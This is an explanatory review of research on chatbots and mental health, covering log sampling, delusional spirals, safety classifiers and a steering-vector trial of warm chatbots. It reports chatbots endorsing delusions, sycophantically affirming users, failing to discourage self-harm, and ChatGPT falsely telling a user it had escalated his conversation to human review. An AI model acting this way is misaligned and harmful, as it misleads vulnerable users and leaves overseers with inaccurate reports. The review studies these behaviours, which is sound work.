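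In the replays, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts still rose with length, from 30.0% with the short stretch to 41.1% with 350 more earlier messages. Only long conversations have that many earlier messages, so part of the increase may come from comparing different conversations.

### Common and rare behaviour

The logs make it possible to work out how well a random sample would have done. If a share $p$ of messages contain some behaviour, the chance that $n$ random messages include at least one example is

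$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For claims of sentience, $p$ is 0.212, so a random sample of ten chatbot messages includes at least one about 91% of the time. For messages expressing suicidal thoughts, $p$ is 69 in 391,562, and even a random sample of 500 messages includes one only about 8% of the time. An evaluator would need to read about 17,000 messages to have a 95% chance of finding one. Sampling only users' messages roughly halves that number, but it is still more than most evaluators would read.

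Automated screening avoids this problem by covering every message, but it also raises false alarms. People confirmed 69 of the 81 messages that the LLM flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 that it flagged for violent thoughts. Nobody read all of the unflagged messages, so the true counts could be higher. Moore and colleagues mention, for example, that such a tool can miss euphemisms for suicide.

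The formula assumes that each message is an independent draw. That is very nearly true if raters pick single messages at random from the whole collection, but they more often read several in a row, and similar messages tend to cluster. If half of all sentience claims were followed by another in the chatbot's next message, ten consecutive chatbot messages would include at least one claim about 79% of the time, compared with 91% for ten picked at random.

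Clustering makes rare messages even harder to find. An evaluator might read 500 messages as fifty excerpts of ten. If each suicidal message falls in a different ten-message stretch of the logs, the chance of finding at least one is still about 8%. If each stretch that contains any has three, the chance drops to about 3%.

The messages also cluster by user. Two people's logs hold 48% of all the messages, and the five shortest logs together hold less than 1%, so a random sample of messages comes mostly from a few heavy users. Only three of the 19 users wrote more than four suicidal messages. If an evaluator takes all 500 messages from one person's log, the sample may contain no suicidal messages.

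### Escalation and the order of messages

Unordered excerpts cannot show escalation, however many the evaluator draws. Suppose two users have each sent 1,000 messages. One endorses a delusion in 30% of messages throughout, while the other starts at 5% and climbs steadily to 55%. Overall, 30% of the messages in each log endorse a delusion, so random samples from the two logs will have about the same rate, and reading all 1,000 messages in shuffled order will give the same result. An evaluator might guess the order from the content, but can't tell from the rate alone which user is getting worse.

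The evaluator can tell them apart without reading everything, as long as the messages are dated. The second user's rate averages 17.5% in the first half of the log and 42.5% in the second. With 50 random messages from each half, that 25-point difference has a standard error of about nine points, so a sample of this size would probably reveal it.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the order of messages in these logs to study how users and chatbots affected each other. In their model, every delusional message makes later delusional messages more likely, and this influence fades as the conversation goes on. They estimated how strong each kind of influence was at first, on the log-odds scale, and its half-life, counted in messages by whoever was being influenced:

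| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 messages |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 messages |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 messages |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 messages |

The chatbots picked up users' delusions quickly, but that influence soon faded. The influence of the chatbots' own earlier messages on their later ones lasted longest, with a half-life of 2.52 messages. These effects add up when delusional messages follow one another closely. A chatbot that endorses the delusion in every message builds up about four times the influence on itself that a single message would have. This may be how a conversation stays delusional for a long time without any one message having a lasting effect.

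A version of the model in which chatbots had no influence on users fitted the logs clearly worse, but this doesn't prove that the chatbots made anyone more delusional. If a user's illness is getting worse for another reason, the chatbot's replies may reflect that before the user's next messages do, and so help to predict those messages. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that establishing the cause would require an experiment, and that running one would be unethical.

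Even clinicians can find it difficult to decide when a conversation became dangerous. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) tested an automated safety system on conversations of up to 18 turns. The system and the human annotators agreed almost perfectly on whether a conversation contained a risk, but less well on where the risk began. Among conversations in which at least two annotators agreed, they placed the start at the same turn only 61.3% of the time.

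### Seeing, adding up and acting

Allan Brooks, who owns a small business in Canada, spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT in the spring of 2025. It convinced him that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. He stopped believing this after about three weeks, with help from Google's Gemini. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later got his permission to study the transcripts, which total more than a million words.

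Adler (2025) ran OpenAI's own safety classifiers, programs that label text, on the transcripts after the event. OpenAI had developed them with the MIT Media Lab and released them publicly in March 2025. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* describes how they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, the classifiers labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages in a sample of 200 as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming Brooks's uniqueness.

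The behaviour was easy to see in short excerpts. With 85% of replies flagged for agreement, two random replies would include at least one flagged reply about 98% of the time. It is harder to know what a flag means, because chatbots also agree with many people who are well.

Counting flags across many replies identifies users in a delusional spiral much more reliably than a single flag does. Suppose one user in 10,000 is in such a spiral, and the classifier flags 85% of the replies to these users and 30% of the replies to everyone else. A single flagged reply raises the probability that its recipient is in a spiral to only about 1 in 3,500. If at least 15 of 20 replies to the same user are flagged, the probability is about two in three.

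That calculation is optimistic because it treats the flags as independent and all other users as alike. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) looked for risk factors in 6,237 chatbot replies from the *DelusionEval* conversations and found that flags tended to recur in the next reply and to appear together. Twenty replies in a row therefore provide less evidence than twenty scattered ones. A novelist whose chatbot praises every chapter might also get 15 flags out of 20. A high count is a good reason for a person to read the conversation, not a diagnosis. Moore and colleagues recommend using their own tool in roughly this way.

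It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI was monitoring the classifiers' output. Adler told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Futurism noted that OpenAI had not said whether it was using the classifiers at all. Adler's analysis therefore shows that the company could have detected the problem, but not that it detected the problem and ignored it.

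The failure to act is better documented. When Brooks realised what had happened, ChatGPT told him that it had sent the conversation to OpenAI for human review, which it could not do. He then wrote to OpenAI's support team, described severe psychological harm and offered the full transcripts. The team replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and managing what it remembered. He objected and got a general message about chatbots making mistakes, and a third attempt went no better. By then OpenAI did not need a classifier to detect the problem, because Brooks had already recognised it across the conversation and reported it. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

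In a more serious case, OpenAI's systems did detect the danger at the time, flagging a Canadian 18-year-old's account for violent content in June 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the company banned the account but did not refer her to the police. In February 2026, according to the police, she killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack that she had opened a second account.

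Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, describes allegations that OpenAI's investigators considered the threat credible and recommended telling the police, but that the company's public-affairs team overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations influenced the decision, though its chief executive has apologised for not alerting the police. Whatever the courts decide, better detection in the first account would not have helped much, because the company had already detected the threat. It still had to decide whom to tell and to recognise the same person when she came back.

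OpenAI has since tried to connect warning signs across conversations using the safety notes described earlier. It keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious risks, currently suicide, self-harm and harm to others. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. They might help with a user who mentions a weapon in one conversation and a school in another. They might well not have covered Brooks's case, because his delusions were mainly about mathematics and saving the world.

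They would almost certainly not cover the woman in the earlier example. Her chatbot never claims to be sentient, declares its love or encourages violence, so most of the 28 codes would not apply to any of its 600 replies. Many replies would probably count as affirming, but so would many replies to users who are doing well. The warning sign in her case is that she consults the chatbot before answering her partner's texts, and a tool that only labels messages does not measure that habit.

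## Four weeks of daily conversation in a randomised trial

Moore and colleagues had no comparison group for the harmed users whose chat logs they studied. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets which chatbot, so the chatbot probably caused any later difference between the groups. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later. The researchers come mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

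Each participant was randomly assigned one version of the chatbot. Some versions were cold and businesslike, while others behaved as if they wanted a relationship with the user. Random assignment also determined whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations, and whether the participant discussed personal and emotional matters or British politics. People in the four-week group rated the chatbot every day, answered questions about their attachment to it every week, and filled in questionnaires about their wellbeing at the start and end of the month. A third of them had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, though only 4% did so daily.

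The paper exists in more than one version, including a 2026 revision, and some estimates differ slightly between versions.

### Setting the warmth

If Kirk and colleagues had used written instructions to make a chatbot warm or businesslike, a participant who wanted a friend might have asked a cold chatbot to be friendlier, and it would probably have done so. When the researchers tested chatbots that were following written instructions, a request to be less friendly lowered their relationship-seeking scores by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale. If participants can change their own treatment like this, the groups no longer differ only by chance.

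The researchers instead used a steering vector, which changes a model's internal state directly. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every piece of the text as a long list of numbers. If $h$ is one of these lists, steering replaces it with

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

where $v$ is a fixed list of the same length and $\lambda$ is the dose. If $h$ were only two numbers, (2, −1), and $v$ were (0.5, 1), a dose of 1 would give (2.5, 0) and a dose of −0.5 would give (1.75, −1.5). The later layers work from the altered numbers, so the chatbot's manner changes without any instruction that a user could argue with. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, from the coldest version to the most relationship-seeking.

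To find $v$, Kirk and colleagues had language models write thousands of test cases, each with one reply that seeks a relationship and one that avoids it. They left the model's own parameters alone and adjusted only $v$. For each example, the training procedure picks a direction $d$, either +1 or −1, at random, and measures how much adding $dv$ favours the warm reply:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{P(\text{warm}\mid h+dv)}{P(\text{warm}\mid h)} - \log\frac{P(\text{cold}\mid h+dv)}{P(\text{cold}\mid h)}$$

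It then adjusts $v$ to reduce the loss, $-\log\left(1/(1+e^{-0.1\,d\,\Delta})\right)$. Suppose $d$ is 1 and adding $v$ doubles the probability of the warm reply and halves that of the cold one. Then $\Delta = \log 4 \approx 1.39$, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63. When $d$ is −1, the loss falls only if subtracting $v$ makes the cold reply more likely relative to the warm one, so training makes the same vector work in both directions.

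The resulting vector gave the researchers good control over relationship-seeking. Each unit of $\lambda$ raised an LLM judge's score for it by 2.39 points out of ten, compared with 1.83 for written instructions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 for GPT-4o. Requests to change style moved the steered model by less than 0.25 points, although the researchers tested this at $\lambda = \pm 1.5$, stronger than any setting in the trial. The unsteered model ($\lambda = 0$) changed style on request as easily as the instructed models, so the main comparison excludes it and compares the two warm versions (0.5 and 1) with the two cold ones (−0.5 and −1).

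A dose of 0.5 doesn't guarantee the same warmth in every reply. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, finds that steering works on average but that its effect varies between samples. This variation matters little when the researchers average over thousands of conversations, but two people on the same dose may have talked to chatbots that behaved rather differently.

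A bigger difficulty is that the vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its average score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, so the trial can't show whether people responded to the warmth or the sycophancy. Warmth that comes from ordinary training seems to have similar side effects. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), in *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want*, report that chatbots trained to sound warmer became up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs. A company that makes its chatbot warmer would probably also make it more sycophantic, so the result may be realistic even though it doesn't isolate the effect of warmth.

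The researchers needed a model whose internal state they could edit, so they used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024. It was far smaller than the leading systems even at the time of the trial. A more capable chatbot might be more useful, whichever manner it used, or more convincing as a friend, and the trial can't establish how that would change the results.

### The first session and the twentieth

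In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, partly because people had come to like the cold versions more. Helpfulness ratings did not differ between the warm and cold versions.

If we extended a straight line through the two engagement figures, the lead would reach zero about eleven sessions after the trial ended, but it could just as well have settled at 3 or 4 points. People often find a new thing exciting and then get used to it, but they don't necessarily come to dislike it.

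Users' mood followed a similar pattern. Participants rated how they felt immediately before and after each conversation, and the warm versions left them 2.9 points more positive on average than the cold ones did. The effect on mood declined by 0.12 points per session for the warm versions and by 0.04 for the cold ones, though the second decline was too small to distinguish from zero. If both declines were steady, the warm versions' advantage would have shrunk from about 3.7 points to 2.1 over the month.

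Several other outcomes moved the opposite way, with little or no difference after one conversation and a clear one after a month:

| Outcome | Warm minus cold, one conversation | Warm minus cold, four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 11 points | 4 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 0.6 points (not significant) | 5.8 points |
| Impression that AI seems conscious | No clear difference | 11.0 points |
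| Emotional health | No clear difference | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | No clear difference | 0.05 standard deviations (not significant) |

The engagement figures come from the first and last sessions of the four-week group. For the other rows, the middle column comes from participants who had only one conversation.

The trial did not randomly assign people to the groups, which is one of its main limitations. People willing to talk to a chatbot every weekday for a month may already be keener on chatbots. But within each group, the trial did randomly assign who got a warm version, so the 5.8 points and the 0.6 points are both fair estimates of how warmth affected the people in that group. By a rough calculation, the gap between them is about three times its standard error. Warmth may work differently on people who sign up for a month, but the extra 19 conversations seem a more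 natural explanation for the gap.

Comparisons of the two groups' overall levels are weaker evidence. At the end of the study, participants learned that the servers would shut down and could either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish at once. About 44% of the four-week group said goodbye, compared with 28% of those who had just had their only conversation. Kirk and colleagues describe the four-week group as twice as likely to say goodbye, but that figure is the ratio of the odds. The rate was a little over 50% higher. Some of that difference may come from who volunteered.

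Some relationship effects took less than a month to appear. Participants placed the warm versions 14.5 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, one of the largest differences in the trial, although on average they still thought of the chatbot as a tool. They held this view by the first weekly measurement, and it stayed about the same afterwards. An evaluator who only wanted to know whether users regard a chatbot as a friend could probably find out in a week.

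### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues interpret these results using a distinction from addiction research. "Liking" is the pleasure something gives, and "wanting" is the urge to seek it out or continue with it. The two usually go together, but repeated exposure can separate them, so a smoker may crave the tenth cigarette of the day but hardly enjoy it.

The trial measured liking through daily ratings of how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. Its main measure of wanting was separation distress, a weekly rating of how upset participants would be to lose the chatbot. Separation distress was 6 points higher with the warm versions. The wish for future AI companionship also counts as evidence of wanting, and among people who had used a chatbot for a month, those with more separation distress tended to have a stronger wish for it.

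As participants grew more attached, their sense of understanding and connection fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions, plus a further 0.5 points a week for each unit of $\lambda$. From the first weekly rating to the fourth, that amounts to a fall of about 6.6 points for the warmest version and 3.6 for the coldest.

The subject of conversation also affected attachment. People who discussed emotional matters relied on the chatbot more than those who discussed politics, by 7.2 points in the first week and 10.1 in the fourth. The difference in self-disclosure more than doubled, from 4.2 points to 9.3, but separation distress was not clearly higher (1.9 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 4.3). These figures are averages across the warm and cold versions, so some growth in reliance seems to come simply from talking about one's life every day.

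Because people can easily overstate their attachment on a questionnaire, Kirk and colleagues also recorded whether participants chose to say goodbye to the chatbot, which took extra time for no extra pay. Those who said goodbye had reported more separation distress, averaging 65.6 compared with 35.9 for those who left at once. But people with warm versions were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones. The rate was highest for the moderately warm version and also rather high for the coldest. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people were curious how such a cold chatbot would handle a farewell. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. Curiosity is a reasonable explanation, but the trial's only behavioural measure of attachment still shows no clear average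 effect of warmth.

The researchers also looked for the separation of liking and wanting in individuals. They fitted a trend to each person's ratings and sorted the participants by whether each trend went up or down:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| Liking fell | 23.4% | 19.1% |

In 23.4% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, a pattern Kirk and colleagues call the dependency profile. A share this large needs no special process to explain it. Wanting rose in 68.2% of people and liking fell in 42.5%, so if the two trends were independent, about 29% of people would have had both (0.682 × 0.425). The actual share is lower because liking and wanting tended to rise or fall together.

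The profile also includes very mild cases, such as someone whose enjoyment fell from 70 to 69 while their separation distress rose from 10 to 11. In a further analysis that used the size of the trends, the gap between wanting and liking widened by 0.44 to 0.65 standard deviations more under the conditions most like AI companionship. This is better evidence of an effect than the 23.4% figure because it compares people randomly assigned to different chatbots or topics.

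None of this establishes addiction. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) of the AI Security Institute describes seeking more AI companionship while enjoying it less as "addiction-like". Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 other studies of robots and chatbots that sets much stricter criteria for such terms. It defines problematic use as losing control of the habit, letting it crowd out the rest of life, or carrying on despite real harm. Even attachment, in the strict psychological sense, requires more than distress at separation. The person must also want to stay close to the other, turn to them for comfort, and use them as a secure base from which to explore.

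The trial could hardly have detected a loss of control, because it paid people to come back. A participant who turned up for all 20 sessions may have wanted the conversation or the money. The most direct sign of wanting would be opening the chatbot when nothing requires it, as the woman in the earlier example does when her partner texts.

### Reading the number needed to harm

To express how much warmth adds to the risk of the dependency profile, Kirk and colleagues borrow a measure from medicine. The number needed to harm is how many people must receive a treatment for one more of them to be harmed than would have been otherwise:

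$$\text{NNH} = \frac{1}{\text{risk with the treatment} - \text{risk without it}}$$

For every 23 people who use a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more develops the profile of dependence. (Another version of the paper gives 20.) This is a rise in risk of about 4.3 percentage points, since 1/23 is 0.043, and not the total share of users who become dependent. The published odds ratio implies that roughly 21% of people with cold versions had the profile. Of 230 people, then, about 48 would have it with a cold chatbot and about 58 with a warm one, so warmth accounts for about ten of the 58.

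The number falls to 11 (12 in the other version) when the researchers compare warm chatbots discussing emotional subjects with cold chatbots discussing politics. This is closer to the contrast between using a chatbot as a companion and using it as a reference book. The share of people with the profile rises from about 18% with the cold chatbots to about 27% with the warm ones, so a third of the cases in the warm group are due to the combination of warmth and emotional subjects.

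Both numbers are imprecise. If the researchers divided participants evenly among the five doses, the difference of 4.3 points has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. The number needed to harm could then be as low as 12 or as high as several hundred. Kirk and colleagues also used a one-sided test, which checks only for an increase in risk and reaches statistical significance more easily than a two-sided test. The effect of emotional topics alone (one extra case per 28 people, p = 0.037) would have missed the usual 0.05 threshold on a two-sided test.

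Even a small increase in risk would matter for a product with many users. At one extra case of harm per 23 users, a chatbot with 100 million regular users would produce more than four million extra cases by switching from a cold manner to a warm one. That figure is worrying only if "harm" is the right word. In medicine the word usually refers to something like a stroke, whereas here it refers to two trend lines that point in different directions over four weeks. Nobody has yet followed these people to see whether the pattern leads to anything worse.

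### Wellbeing after a month

Kirk and colleagues used questionnaires to measure depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social ties, then combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations between people who used warm and cold versions of the chatbot, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05. (Another version of the paper gives −0.02, from −0.10 to 0.06.) Social health didn't differ significantly either. Compared with a month of using a cold chatbot, a month of using a warm one therefore neither noticeably helped nor harmed the average person.

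A few people can be badly affected without changing the average much. If a warm chatbot lowered emotional health by a full standard deviation in one user in 25 and had no effect on the rest, the average would fall by 0.04 standard deviations, which is inside the narrower interval. People like those in Moore and colleagues' logs would probably be rarer than that in a sample of the general population, so the trial is not evidence for or against what happened to them.

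The subject of conversation seemed to matter slightly more than the chatbot's manner. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.09 standard deviations lower than those who discussed politics (interval from −0.17 to −0.02). This is a little surprising, since people presumably discuss their troubles with a chatbot to feel better. Compared with the single-conversation group, the politics group had improved and the emotional group had stayed about the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore think that emotional conversations are more a missed opportunity than a direct harm. But people weren't randomly assigned to either a single conversation or a month of them. If people who sign up for a month tend to improve anyway, the politics group's gain could be ordinary improvement that the emotional conversations prevented. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that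 the two subjects differed slightly in their effects than that either one improved or harmed emotional health.

Kirk and colleagues suspect that heavy use could do harm by crowding out healthier activities. Their trial was poorly suited to detecting this because the sessions were short. Someone who spends a few minutes a day with a chatbot still has time to ring her sister. The woman in the earlier example gives up her evenings to it, so the lack of any effect on social health in the trial is weak evidence about her. The trial also had no group that avoided chatbots, so the cold versions could have had effects that a comparison between warm and cold would miss.

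### Whether early preferences mislead

Kirk and colleagues argue that relationship-seeking chatbots look best in a single interaction, so training on preferences collected at that stage favours immediate appeal over long-term benefit to users. Gausen makes the same argument in her talk.

The engagement ratings support only part of this. Early ratings exaggerated the advantage of the warm versions nearly threefold, but a developer who asked the same question at the twentieth session would still have chosen a warm version.

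Waiting would make training favour warmth less strongly, though perhaps not by as much as the shrinking lead suggests. Suppose that engagement ratings are spread in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points. If we then picked one user of a warm version and one of a cold version at random, the warm version would have the higher rating about 62% of the time in the first session and 54% in the twentieth. Put those percentages into the idealised training described at the start, with two equally likely replies and an optimisation strength of 5, and the chatbot ends up giving the warm reply 92% of the time with the first-session ratings and 71% with the later ones. With enough optimisation, even a four-point lead produces a chatbot that is nearly always warm. (The participants never compared two versions, so real pairwise choices might differ more.)

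The sharper conflict is between engagement and the other outcomes, and it exists at both the beginning and the end of the month. In the twentieth session, the warm versions were more engaging, but they also left people more distressed at the thought of losing them and keener on AI companionship, with no benefit to their emotional or social health. Asking users later how engaging they find the chatbot doesn't resolve this conflict, so a developer has to ask about the other outcomes too.

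The moderately warm version, at 0.5, was the most engaging, and it also produced the strongest attachment, the greatest wish for future companionship and the strongest tendency to see the chatbot as a friend. The warmest version scored lower on all of these, perhaps because people found so much emotion from a machine off-putting. A company that tested all five versions and kept the most engaging would therefore have chosen the one that people found hardest to give up. When Kirk and colleagues scored 100 commercial and open models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking, recent models clustered around the equivalent of 0.3, closer to the most engaging version than to the unsteered model.

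Ratings may be especially misleading for lonelier people. Participants who began the trial with worse social health found the chatbots less engaging than others did, by 2.9 points per standard deviation, but ended with a greater wish for AI companionship, by 3.2 points. A developer who looked only at engagement might conclude that the product mattered less to them. The trial did not randomise loneliness, so something else about these people could explain both results. The researchers also tested whether the combination of a warm chatbot and emotional subjects affected lonely people, or any other group they examined, more than it affected everyone else. None of these 104 tests gave a significant result after correction for multiple testing.

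The argument against training on early preferences also depends on whether attachment without any change in wellbeing is bad for people. Someone can be upset when a favourite café closes without having been dependent on it. But people usually still enjoy going to a café they are fond of, whereas users of the warm versions felt less understood each week and wanted more. Four weeks is too short to tell whether, if that pattern continued for a year, the attachment would fade along with the enjoyment or keep people talking to a chatbot that no longer did much for them.

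Kirk and colleagues see some promise in the cold versions because people grew to like them, but they admit they don't know whether ordinary users would stay long enough for this to happen. Participants found the cold versions 11 points less engaging in the first session but were paid to come back, whereas a customer who felt the same way could switch to another app.

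## Long studies that disagree, and short measures that stand in for them

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people's emotional health was about the same after a month with a warm chatbot as after a month with a cold one. Other researchers have followed chatbot users for between a week and a year, and their results conflict.

Two studies found benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) reports that people felt less lonely after each of seven daily conversations with a friendly chatbot. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau et al., 2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot designed by Dartmouth College researchers, and found that its users' symptoms improved more than those of people on a waiting list.

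Three other studies linked heavier use to worse outcomes. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of ChatGPT by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed adults in four countries. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, an app with thousands of chatbot characters. Finally, *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied how people who already had an AI companion responded to a new chatbot, but did not measure whether it was good for them.

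| Study | People | Length | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 676 who finished | 7 days | A daily survey with no chatbot | Less lonely after each conversation |
| Heinz and colleagues | 210 | 4 weeks | Waiting list | Fewer symptoms of depression, anxiety and disordered eating |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Other versions of ChatGPT and other subjects | Heavier users did worse |
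| Hwang and colleagues | 110, of whom 84 finished | 4 weekly sessions | Participants' own AI companions | From the third week, people saw the new chatbot much as they saw their own |
| Folk and Dunn | 2,149, of whom 979 answered every survey | 12 months | None | More social use preceded more isolation, on one of two measures |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,182, of whom 439 returned | About 12 months | None | Continued heavy use went with lower wellbeing |

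### Assigned use and chosen use

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to use a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or subjects of their choice. They asked for at least five minutes of conversation a day, but participants decided how long to talk, and their daily averages ranged from one minute to nearly 28. Those who talked for longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable.

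Participants chose how long to use the chatbot, so the loneliness may have come first. Folk and Dunn found signs of influence in both directions. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that people who felt more isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated after that. Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's initial loneliness, but that can't account for a participant whose relationship ended in the second week and who then felt lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more.

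The first version of their paper, from March 2025, also reported an advantage for voice. Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users. However, the kind of chatbot affected how long people used it, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the expressive voice. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore keener than most text users, though six minutes was about average for the expressive voice. By comparing people with equal minutes, the researchers compared different kinds of people and lost some of the benefit of random assignment.

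The abstract of a later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of voice or subject. Only the link between heavier use and worse outcomes remains. The later version gives developers no reason to promote voice to lonely users, as they might have done after reading the first.

The trial could also have missed attachment that forms quickly. Fang and colleagues first measured dependence after a week of use and treated that measurement as the starting point. By the first weekly measurement in Kirk and colleagues' trial, people had already settled on how much of a friend the chatbot was.

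Zhang and colleagues had even less control over who used what. They recruited people who had been on Character.AI for at least a month, half of them for more than a year, so some effects may have occurred before the first survey. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and those who did reported less time with other people and lower wellbeing. The researchers suggest that the chatbots displaced human company. But only the second survey measured time with people, and it measured current chatbot use and wellbeing at the same time. Someone who had moved to a new city, for example, might have lost their friends before turning to the app.

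The association is also small. Each additional standard deviation in intensity of use at the start was associated, through continued use, with wellbeing about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. If chatbots caused that difference, it would matter across millions of users, but ordinary differences between people could easily produce it.

### What the comparison group was doing

In the seven-day study by De Freitas and colleagues, the control group only answered questions about loneliness, which took 1.4 minutes a day. The chatbot group spent about 20 minutes a day, including a 15-minute conversation. On a 100-point scale, the chatbot group's average loneliness was 36.6 before a conversation and 30.7 afterwards.

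Loneliness also fell in the control group, by 1.4 points a day. That is about 8.5 points from the first day to the seventh, more than the average relief from a conversation. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may have found the daily questions caring. Without a control group, the researchers might have credited the whole week's improvement to the chatbot.

The relief may not have lasted until the next day. If it had, the chatbot group should have arrived at each new conversation less lonely than the control group. But its members' loneliness scores averaged 36.6 on arrival, while the control group's averaged 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on the second, third and fifth days. The study is good evidence that people feel less lonely for a while after a conversation, but weak evidence that a week of conversations reduces their loneliness in a lasting way.

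De Freitas and colleagues also compared a chatbot with a human stranger in a single-session experiment. Fifteen minutes with the chatbot reduced loneliness by 6.8 points, and 15 minutes with the stranger reduced it by 7.1. Judged on that session alone, the two would seem equally good. The results differed when Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) had people talk to either a supportive chatbot or a random human peer every day (abstract in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*). Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that loneliness fell over time among those who texted a person but not among those who used the chatbot. One likely reason is that, after several days of texting, participants may have felt they had made a friend.

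The Therabot trial had an easier comparison, a waiting list. People on a waiting list get no treatment, and some may put off looking for help elsewhere because they expect treatment soon. Suppose depression scores improve by 5 points with a therapy chatbot, 4 with a daily diary and 1 on a waiting list. The chatbot beats the waiting list by 4 points but the diary by only 1. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* lists three explanations from the researchers for Therabot's success: its basis in established therapies, its availability at any hour and its natural conversation. Comparing Therabot with a waiting list can't separate the effects of these from one another, or from the effect of a daily prompt to think about one's mental health. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) also reports that users trusted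 Therabot about as much as they would a human professional, but the trial had no group that saw a professional.

Even so, the result doesn't conflict with those of Fang or Zhang. Therabot's users had clinical symptoms, so they had more room to improve than a general sample, and the chatbot was meant to treat those symptoms. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) quotes the researchers distinguishing Therabot from companion chatbots, which are engaging but "not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms". The same language model could be used for both a good therapy tool and a harmful companion.

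### Dropout, questionnaires and old models

People who leave a long study often differ from those who stay. De Freitas and colleagues lost 23% of the chatbot group and 14% of the control group. If the people who disliked the chatbot left, the results would make it look better than it was. The researchers got similar results when they included the dropouts and when they matched the two groups on demographics. This eases the concern, but people of the same age and sex can still differ in how much they enjoy chatbots.

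Zhang and colleagues lost 63% of their participants. Most of that loss had an innocuous cause, since about 700 of the 743 people who didn't return had stopped using Prolific, where the researchers had recruited them. But those who returned weren't typical of the original sample. Each standard-deviation increase in intensity of use at the start was associated with about 37% lower odds of returning, and unhappier people were more likely to return. The researchers corrected for differences they had measured, but those corrections can't account for heavy users who dropped out for reasons the first survey didn't ask about.

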